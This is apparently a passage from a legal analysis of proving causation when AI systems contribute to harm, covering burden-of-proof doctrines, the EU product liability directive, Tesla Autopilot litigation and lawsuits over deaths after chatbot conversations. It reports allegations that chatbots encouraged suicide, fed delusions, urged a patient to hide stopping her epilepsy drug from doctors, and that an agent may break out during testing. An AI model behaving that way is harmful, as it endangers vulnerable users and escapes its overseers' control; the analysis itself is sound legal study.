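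The all-or-nothing rule also produces a smaller total error. Paying nobody leaves five families $3 million short each, an error of $15 million. Paying every family a third gives ten families $1 million too much each and leaves five $2 million short each, an error of $20 million. The legal scholar David Kaye defended the ordinary standard with this kind of argument in 1982.

The legal scholar David Rosenberg argued in 1984 that courts should use proportional liability when a product exposes many people to the same risk. In such cases, the all-or-nothing rule repeats the same mistake, always in favor of the same defendant. This argument is strong when a developer sells one system to hundreds of hospitals, but weaker when a doctor makes a single mistake, because there is no long series of cases over which the payments could average out.

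### The objection to bare statistics

Judges are often unwilling to find a defendant liable on statistics alone, even when the statistics make it more likely than not that the defendant caused the harm. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a Massachusetts woman's car off course at night and she hit a parked vehicle. She could not identify the bus, but only one company had a license to run a regular service on that street. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to prove the bus belonged to that company.

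Cohen's best-known example is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. If the organizer sues a spectator chosen at random, there is a 50.1% chance that he climbed the fence. The organizer could win against all 1,000 on the same evidence, including the 499 who paid. Similarly, if a triage system raises deaths from 10 to 30 per 10,000, all 30 families can cite the same statistics, including the ten whose relatives would have died anyway.

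Philosophers have tried to explain what bare statistical evidence lacks. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence about an individual must have a causal connection to the fact it supports. If an eyewitness saw a spectator climb the fence, his climbing caused her testimony, whereas the number of unsold tickets has no such connection to him in particular. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that deciding lawsuits on bare statistics gives people poor incentives, because a spectator who knows he will lose whether or not he pays for admission has no legal reason to pay.

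The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends one reply, that all evidence is statistical in the end. We trust an eyewitness, for example, because people in her position are usually right. This doesn't fully answer Thomson, because the eyewitness would probably have testified differently if the spectator had bought a ticket, while the number of unsold tickets would have been almost the same.

A better reply for AI systems is that a developer, unlike the spectator, has some control over the statistic. If it makes its triage system safer, the death rate falls and so does its liability. The wrongdoer is also known, unlike in the bus case. The court still doesn't know whether the patient would have lived, and sometimes no better evidence will ever exist. A court that refuses statistics in such cases effectively decides that the family must lose. But if the family has the hospital's log and offers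 only death rates, a court can reasonably be suspicious.

### Four doctrines that relax proof

Courts have sometimes relaxed the ordinary standard for proving causation when it would leave an obvious victim without compensation. Each of the resulting doctrines addresses a particular kind of uncertainty.

| Leading case | What nobody could establish | What the court allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948) | Which of two careless people caused the injury | Each must pay in full unless he proves he did not cause it |
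| *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (California, 1980) | Which of many companies made the product | Each pays according to its share of the market |
| *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (House of Lords, 2002) | Which of several exposures to the same substance caused a disease | Materially increasing the risk is enough |
| *Herskovits v. Group Health* (Washington, 1983) | Whether a patient would have survived with proper care | The family can claim for the lost chance of survival |

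In *Summers*, two hunters fired carelessly in the plaintiff's direction and a pellet hit him in the eye. Each hunter had a 50% chance of having fired it, so the plaintiff could not have won against either under the ordinary standard of proof. The court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters because both had acted wrongly. The same reasoning could apply if two companies' AI agents each sent a faulty command and only one took effect. It would not apply if only one agent had made a mistake and the other possible cause was a power failure.

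Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumors. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which had supplied her mother. Under the court's rule, a company with 30% of the market would pay 30% of her damages, provided the companies she sued together held a substantial share. Over many such cases, each company pays for roughly the harm it caused. The method depends on the products being equally dangerous, so it would suit vendors that sell identical copies of one model better than vendors whose triage systems have different error rates.

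The workers in *Fairchild* developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to it. Doctors could not determine whose asbestos was responsible. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court extended the *Fairchild* rule to a woman exposed to asbestos only at work and in ordinary air. Her employer had to pay even though the workplace exposure had raised her risk by just 18%, far short of a doubling.

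A triage claim looks more like *Wilsher v. Essex* (1988), in which doctors gave a premature baby too much oxygen and he became almost blind. The oxygen could have caused this, but so could several conditions common in premature babies. The House of Lords held that adding another possible cause did not prove causation. The label and an untreatable disease are likewise different kinds of cause, so *Fairchild* probably wouldn't help the patient's family.

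The loss-of-a-chance doctrine would help them more. In *Herskovits*, a delayed diagnosis of lung cancer allegedly cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, so the ordinary rule would have defeated his family's claim. Suppose the triage patient would have had a 40% chance of survival in the hospital and had none at home. If the loss is $3 million, her family could claim 40% of it, or $1.2 million. But courts that award full damages when the chance was above one half, and a share when it was below, will charge hospitals more than the total harm they cause. English law does not allow claims for lost chances of recovery. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords rejected one from a man whose chance had fallen from 42% to 25%.

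None of these four doctrines addresses the possibility that the doctor would have sent the patient home anyway. A rule from lawsuits over missing warnings comes closer to addressing it. In *Coffman v. Keene* (1993), New Jersey's highest court applied a presumption that a person who received no warning would have followed one, which the defendant can rebut. A court could similarly presume that a doctor would have followed a correct label. Because clinicians frequently overrule such software, this presumption would be wrong fairly often, so the developer would need a real opportunity to rebut it.

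### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union has written presumptions like these into legislation. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, explicitly including software, whether or not they were careless. Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but it lists situations in which a court must presume some of these.

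| Situation | What the court presumes | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | The developer withholds its test results |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The developer skipped a safety check required for medical software |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | Defect | The software labels every patient low-risk |
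| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | The software misses a disease, and a patient dies of it untreated |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Experts cannot work out how the model produced its scores |

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The developer could do so with an autopsy showing the disease was untreatable, or a log showing the doctor signed the discharge before the label appeared.

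Suppose the evidence leaves the probability of causation somewhere between 40% and 70%. Neither side can show whether the figure is above or below one half, so the side with the burden of proof loses. That is the family without a presumption of causation, and the developer with one. In effect, the presumption moves the court from skeptical to credulous attribution. The change may be larger or smaller in practice, because the directive does not state how strong the rebuttal must be.

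Some of the presumptions help the family less than they appear to. The one for obvious malfunctions applies only if the claimant has shown that the malfunction caused the damage. If the defendant withholds evidence, the court presumes a defect but not causation. The disclosure rule covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the family is suing only the developer, the rule may not cover the log of when the doctor signed the discharge, which probably belongs to the hospital.

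The word "likely" in the last row of the table is also unclear. If it means "more probable than not", it helps claimants little in countries where that is already the standard of proof. It would help them much more in Germany, where the ordinary standard is higher.

The directive also changes the baseline to software without the defect, because the claimant has to link the death to the defect. That software might still have given the patient the wrong label, since even good triage software misses some patients. If an acceptable version would have missed her too, the defect did not cause her death, even if the wrong label did. Replay is useful here because engineers can run a repaired version on her data.

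Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, so a doctor's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient's family. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the third party under national law.

The Court of Justice of the European Union had already moved in this direction in a 2017 ruling, described in Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, in a case against the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur. The court allowed national judges to infer defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without a scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease. But it barred countries from treating causation as proved whenever a fixed list of facts was present. Article 10 goes further by requiring a presumption in certain situations, which the defendant can rebut.

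Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and at least four of the 27 had done so by early December. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria had consulted on a draft but had not sent a government bill to parliament by 4 December.

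The rules may also differ between countries. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing law as consistently with it as they can. In every country, the new rules cover only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A family whose hospital installed its software in 2025 will usually have to rely on the 1985 directive, which contains none of these presumptions.

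### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive for claims that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

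The proposal would have done little for the triage patient's family. If a claimant proved fault and it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that it had. But the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm, which the family cannot do. The proposal's introductory text also excluded harm from a human decision that merely took an AI system's advice into account.

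Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to revive such rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the center-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

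The AI Act lets regulators investigate and fine companies, but it does not give victims a right to compensation. The new product liability rules do, but with gaps that matter for incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The rules compensate people but not companies, and exclude property used only for work. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which may be true of an agent that breaks out during testing. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, makes a similar point about European businesses harmed by AI companies' experiments. Van Sparrentak's proposal would close the gap for testing, but claimants would still have to prove what would have happened without the AI system's action, unless the new act also included a presumption on that question.

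### Liability in the United States

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still use other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The triage developer therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its model produced the label on its own, but it can still argue that the doctor would have sent the patient home anyway.

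In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver and the maker of a partly automated car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages against the company and $200 million in punitive damages.

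Tesla's 33% is its share of responsibility for the crash, not the probability that Autopilot caused it. The jury had to find that Tesla's product was a cause before it could hold the company liable and divide responsibility. In principle, McGee's inattention and the car's design could both have been but-for causes, each with a probability of 100%.

Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The dispute is about which alternative car to use as the comparison. It could be a car with a better emergency braking system, one that blocks Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for, or one that does more to keep the driver's attention. McGee might have left his phone on the floor if he had not trusted the car to drive, but replaying the software cannot test this.

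In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce them to about $129 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and did not focus on causation. Tesla has settled some lawsuits over Autopilot deaths, including one in September 2026 reported in Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Settlements pay the families without a court ruling on what caused the deaths.

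California's lawsuit against OpenAI avoids much of the difficulty of attributing harm to a particular AI action. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A court can ask what would have happened under better safeguards without deciding whether any one agent was necessary for the attack.

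This approach replaces an uncertain counterfactual about an agent with one about its developer that is easier to assess. It also requires the state to specify which safeguards OpenAI should have had. Complete isolation would almost certainly have stopped the attack, while closer monitoring might only have shortened it. OpenAI could accept that isolation would have worked and still argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of attack, which is a dispute about legal causation. The same approach would help the triage patient's family less. A safer testing process might have corrected the label, but the family still wouldn't know what the doctor would have done with the corrected label.

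Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that human and AI contributions can become too entangled to separate. For injuries, they propose replacing "intractable causation inquiries" with strict liability for companies or no-fault schemes for particular industries. This would help when it is unclear whether a person or an AI system made a decision, because the company would pay either way. It would not help determine whether the triage patient could have survived. Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove fault, but they still have to connect the product with the harm. Even a no-fault fund has to decide which deaths qualify, as the American scheme for nuclear weapons workers does with cancers.

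### How people assign causation to AI

Juries and judges bring their own intuitions about causation to these cases. Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested such intuitions in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, which reports five online studies with 689 participants from Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to hacking bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

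| Story | Causal rating of the human | Causal rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| The human tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells the human to make money by hacking | 84 | 56 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 |

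When only the human or only the AI chose the hacking, participants rated whichever chose it as more of a cause. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human higher in either role. Giving the AI more freedom affected its rating only up to a point, as the rating was about the same whether the AI chose only the method or both the method and the goal.

These ratings are not judgments about but-for causation. In the first story, participants rated the human 20 points higher than the AI as a cause, although they thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the human's contribution (24 out of 100) and without the AI's (22). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as lacking autonomy and so hold the person who gave the orders more responsible.

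The way a lawyer describes the system could also influence a jury. In one study, researchers split the AI in the second story into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. Participants rated the tool at 78 and the model at 69. They rated the human at 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI, even though the human did the same thing in both versions. Adding the company that developed the AI also lowered the human user's ratings, but had little effect on the AI's. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause whether it had ignored its safety test results or failed to run the tests.

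The studies all used one story about a deliberate crime, and the participants did not receive a judge's instructions or discuss the case with one another. The story told them exactly what each party did, whereas the triage patient's family can't tell a jury whether the doctor relied on the label. Jurors might fill that gap with the same intuitions, so a judge should ask them, as separate questions, what the doctor would have done with a correct label and who was most to blame.

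## Lawsuits over deaths after chatbot conversations

Since October 2024, families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, killings and the death of a patient who stopped taking her medicine. The unknown context in these cases is mostly the user's state of mind, and the user is often dead, whereas in the triage case it is a doctor's habits and a disease. Nearly everything public about the conversations comes from the plaintiffs' complaints and the chat logs they quote, and the companies dispute what those logs show.

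The claims are of four kinds, and each needs its own baseline.

| Claim | Baseline | Unknown context | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement of self-harm | A chatbot that ends the conversation or gets the user to a person who can help | Whether the user would have acted anyway | Earlier suicidal thoughts, illness, trouble at home or school |
| Violence against others | A chatbot that challenges a delusion or refuses to help | Whether the user would have attacked anyway | Psychosis, alcohol, a grievance, the same information elsewhere |
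| Failure to warn or intervene | A company that closes the account or alerts someone | Whether the user would have switched to another service, and whether the person alerted would have acted | The same, plus inaction by police, doctors or relatives |
| Wrong medical advice | A chatbot that sends the user to a doctor | Whether the user would have followed better advice, and whether it would have worked | The disease itself |

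By early December 2026, judges had decided whether some of these claims could go ahead, but no court had decided in a reported ruling whether a chatbot's replies caused a death.

### Encouragement of self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him when he wrote about his distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the chat logs in their complaint show the model discouraging him from seeking help.

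OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the logs shows Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI said that Raine told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI also said his own "misuse" or "improper use" of ChatGPT may have been a cause.

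His earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious alternative explanation for his death. But most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so the thoughts alone don't show that he would have died that spring. His parents can accept that he was vulnerable and argue that his death required both the vulnerability and the chatbot's replies. American courts generally hold a careless defendant responsible even if a healthier person would not have been harmed.

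The 100 referrals help OpenAI's case if the baseline is a chatbot that recommends a crisis line, because OpenAI can say that Raine had that chatbot and it did not save him. His parents would have a stronger argument if they compared the replies with those of a chatbot that refused to continue, or one that never discouraged him from confiding in people. The misuse argument is about legal responsibility, since the replies could have been a but-for cause even if Raine broke the terms of use.

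Megan Garcia brought the first well-known case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot on the Character.AI app encouraged him. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, writing that the companies, by releasing the app, "created a foreseeable risk of harm" (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling means only that her account would be enough to support those claims if she proved it. The parties settled in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, so she never had to prove it (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

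Other plaintiffs have tried to rule out other causes from the start. Mathias Habib's family sued in October 2026 over his death at 15. Their lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), describe him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If a jury believed this, the probability of necessity (PN) would be higher than for someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could reply that teenagers often hide distress from their families, so failing to find another cause doesn't show that there was none. By contrast, a Californian with bipolar disorder who survived says that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

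A good deal will depend on how much of this jurors hear. In the separate trials over social media and teenagers' mental health, the two sides have argued about whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, as Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports.

#### Necessary, sufficient or contributing?

Most plaintiffs allege that such replies contributed to a suicide. Nobody can plausibly claim that the replies would be enough to cause suicide in most users. Tech Justice Law comes closest when it calls Setzer's death the "predictable result" of the companies' conduct, but that claim is about a vulnerable child after months of conversation.

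That wording fits the law in California, where most of the suits are. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), in which the state's highest court asked whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct need not be the only factor. But under the state's standard jury instructions, it is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, except where several causes were each enough to produce the harm. A family that proves ChatGPT made things worse still has to persuade the jury that the death would not have happened without its replies.

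The baseline can also be what would have happened if the company had made a different decision earlier. In seven suits filed in November 2025, the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released the model GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings (Fortune (2025)). Without that release, these users would probably have talked to an older model. The plaintiffs then have to show that the older model would have replied differently and that the difference would have mattered to the user. Engineers could test the first claim if OpenAI has kept the older model, but they could not test the second.

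#### The user's own act

Courts long treated suicide as a free decision that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the death. They made exceptions when the defendant had caused the person's mental state, or had custody or care of the person, as a hospital does. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's highest court held that church counselors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal man to a psychiatrist. The same year, a California appeals court rejected a claim that a rock song had led a young man to kill himself. OpenAI can argue that a general-purpose chatbot is more like a church counselor or a song than a hospital.

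The plaintiffs answer that a song is the same for every listener, whereas a chatbot receives a user's plans and replies to them. They can add that chatbots have safeguards partly to prevent self-harm, so a company can hardly call self-harm unforeseeable when those safeguards fail. This seems right if the user wrote plainly about suicide, but it is less convincing if he hid his intentions or presented them as fiction.

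The California suits are still at an early stage. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 of them be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

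### Violence against other people

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Both estates are suing OpenAI. His mother's heirs allege that ChatGPT "intensified" his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). The word "intensified" implies that he already had delusions. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate, acknowledges that his mental health had been declining since 2018, with signs of alcohol abuse and suicidal behavior.

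His estate nevertheless explicitly pleads but-for causation in its complaint, alleging that the deaths would not have occurred "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. It also describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe". The two claims are compatible, because if he was ready to believe in that world but nobody else was offering it, his illness and ChatGPT's replies were both necessary. OpenAI's best response is that psychosis produces its own delusions. A man with paranoid delusions often comes to suspect the people he lives with, whether or not he uses a chatbot.

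The ruling closest to the question of causation is a procedural one in this case. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the son's suit because the mother's was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused the son's suicide (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

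ChatGPT's replies could be a but-for cause of one death and not the other. Suppose that without ChatGPT, Soelberg would never have believed his mother was plotting against him but would still have killed himself that summer. The replies were then a but-for cause of her death but not of his. If instead he killed himself because he had killed her, they were a but-for cause of both.

In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

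If a chatbot supplies facts that a web search would have supplied minutes later, its reply may be part of how the attack happened, and so a NESS cause, without being a but-for cause. A search engine does not offer encouragement, so a plaintiff has a stronger causal case if the logs show the chatbot strengthening the gunman's resolve than if they show it answering questions.

A deliberate crime by a third party usually breaks the legal chain of causation. The main exception is when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar walks in. Plaintiffs will say that a model trained to be agreeable is dangerous because some users want approval for violence. Defendants will say that hundreds of millions of people use the same model and very few of them shoot anyone. They can also argue that nobody programmed the particular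 reply, which makes the defect hard to identify, a difficulty that National Law Review describes.

### Failure to warn or intervene

Some plaintiffs object more to the company's inaction than to what the chatbot wrote. A woman who sued in April 2026 claims that ChatGPT fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that OpenAI knew he was dangerous (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). Within days, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing on 6 May (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

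An emergency order like this depends on how likely the user's access to ChatGPT is to produce new harm, not on whether ChatGPT caused the earlier harassment. That likelihood is closer to the probability of sufficiency (PS) than to PN. The woman argued that he would use the chatbot to plan further threats. If the order were a mistake, he would lose little more than a few weeks' access to one chatbot.

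After a death, a claim that the company failed to intervene depends on more causal steps than a claim about what the chatbot said. The company must have had enough information to recognize the danger, an alert would have had to reach someone who would have acted, and the action would have had to prevent the death. If a jury judged each of these 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three hold would be about 51%.

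Plaintiffs can point to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens a particular person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company may receive the same threats in writing and can search for them automatically. OpenAI can reply that it is not anyone's therapist, that very few users who write about violence commit any, and that frequent reports to the police would harm innocent people and discourage users in trouble from speaking openly. These arguments bear on whether a duty should exist, but they don't help decide whether an alert would have saved a particular victim.

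### Why the medical-advice case is easier to trace

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former Amazon engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering her off her anti-seizure drug within weeks, encouraged her to hide this from her doctors and told her that warning signs were part of recovery. 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), which relays an investigation by The New York Times, reports that after she had stopped, she asked whether to restart the drug and taper more slowly, and ChatGPT told her to take nothing the next day either. The official cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI responded that it had retired the model involved and that newer ones were better.

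EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death. But this claim is easier to assess than the others for several reasons. The advice was specific, and it is possible to check whether she followed it. The newspaper obtained her complete chat history, more than 270,000 messages over three years. She was trying to get better, so she was doing what the advice recommended rather than choosing to die. And whether stopping the drug led to her death is a medical question on which randomized evidence exists.

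In 2011, the neurologist Philippe Ryvlin and colleagues pooled 112 trials in which people with hard-to-treat epilepsy received either an additional drug or a placebo. Sudden deaths from epilepsy occurred at a rate of 6.9 per 1,000 person-years with the placebo and 0.9 with an effective dose, a relative risk of nearly 8. For a patient who died suddenly while taking the placebo, the probability that an effective dose would have prevented the death (PN) is therefore at least 87%. The trials included only about 20 such deaths, so the true bound could be much lower.

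Her parents can argue that even this understates the danger, because the trials compared patients who started a drug with patients who did not, and stopping one can itself provoke seizures. OpenAI can argue that it overstates the danger, because the drug may have been protecting her less than it protects the average patient. According to 凤凰网, drugs that had once controlled her epilepsy had stopped working, and she sometimes had several seizures in a day. People with epilepsy this severe also die suddenly while taking their medicine.

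The first link depends on whether better advice would have kept her on the drug. She had already asked ChatGPT to help her change her antidepressants because she feared they affected her thinking, so she might have cut down the epilepsy drug anyway. The logs should record who first suggested cutting it down. If a jury thought there was a 70% chance that she would have stayed on the drug and an 87% chance that this would have saved her, and the two were unrelated, the probability of necessity (PN) would be 61%. Nobody has comparable evidence for any link in Raine's death.

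Wan's parents' case also depends on which reply they treat as the action. When Wan asked whether to restart, she was plainly hesitating, so a different answer would very probably have changed what she did. But doctors usually reintroduce this kind of drug gradually after a long enough gap, and one day's dose might not have protected her in time. Without the original schedule, she might still have stopped taking the drug, but if she had continued, she would have had its full protection. Her parents' case is stronger if they treat the whole course of advice as the action.

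Other medical suits offer less evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot's advice. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, allege that he died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT recommended without a warning (ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*). He had already taken one of the substances, so the baseline has to include what that drug might have done alone. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's advice made him delay care until he had a massive blood clot in the lung (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). As with the triage patient, his doctors would have to say what earlier treatment would have achieved.

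### What population data could add

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not measure how many of them die or how ChatGPT's replies affect them.

Many deaths would follow chatbot conversations even if the conversations had no effect. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 1,400 of 800 million users would die by suicide in an average week. A growing list of such deaths is therefore only weak evidence that chatbots cause harm, and it is not evidence that they are safe.

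Comparing people who confide in chatbots with people who do not may not solve the problem, because people in distress may be more likely to confide in one, which would violate exogeneity. Even in a hypothetical population where chatbots had no effect on anybody, the people who confided in them could die at a higher rate.

| | Confided in a chatbot | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| In severe distress | 20,000 people, 40 deaths | 20,000 people, 40 deaths |
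| Everyone else | 80,000 people, 4 deaths | 880,000 people, 44 deaths |
| Total | 44 deaths per 100,000 | 9 deaths per 100,000 |

The relative risk is 4.7, and the 1 − 1/RR rule gives a probability of necessity of at least 79%, although the true figure is zero. Comparing only people who were equally distressed would correct the error, but no study can measure distress that precisely.

In a survey of 20,847 American adults that Roy Perlis and colleagues published in 2026, people who used generative AI daily had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a daily user's depression would not have occurred without that use. If we ignored confounding, the lower bound on PN would be at most 23%. But depressed people may use chatbots more, so PN could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The survey also measured depression rather than death.

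Randomized trials avoid that problem but have not addressed the question the courts need answered. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among the depressed participants who used Therabot, far more than among those on the waiting list. The trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, and staff read the messages and stepped in when something went wrong, so the results cover only supervised use by people who were not at the greatest risk.

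Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a larger trial the same year with 981 people over four weeks. They randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the topics of conversation, but had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so this result could be confounded in the same way as a survey's.

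A chatbot may also deter some users from suicide, which would violate monotonicity. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students were reporting on a counterfactual and had chosen to keep using the app, so the true share could be much smaller, but even a small share can matter when deaths are rare.

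Defendants will cite such findings, which are relevant as evidence that chatbots do good overall. In a particular case, however, they can help the plaintiff. As with the triage label, once a randomized trial has established the chatbot's net effect on deaths, each extra life it saves implies an extra death it caused, which raises the probability of necessity (PN).

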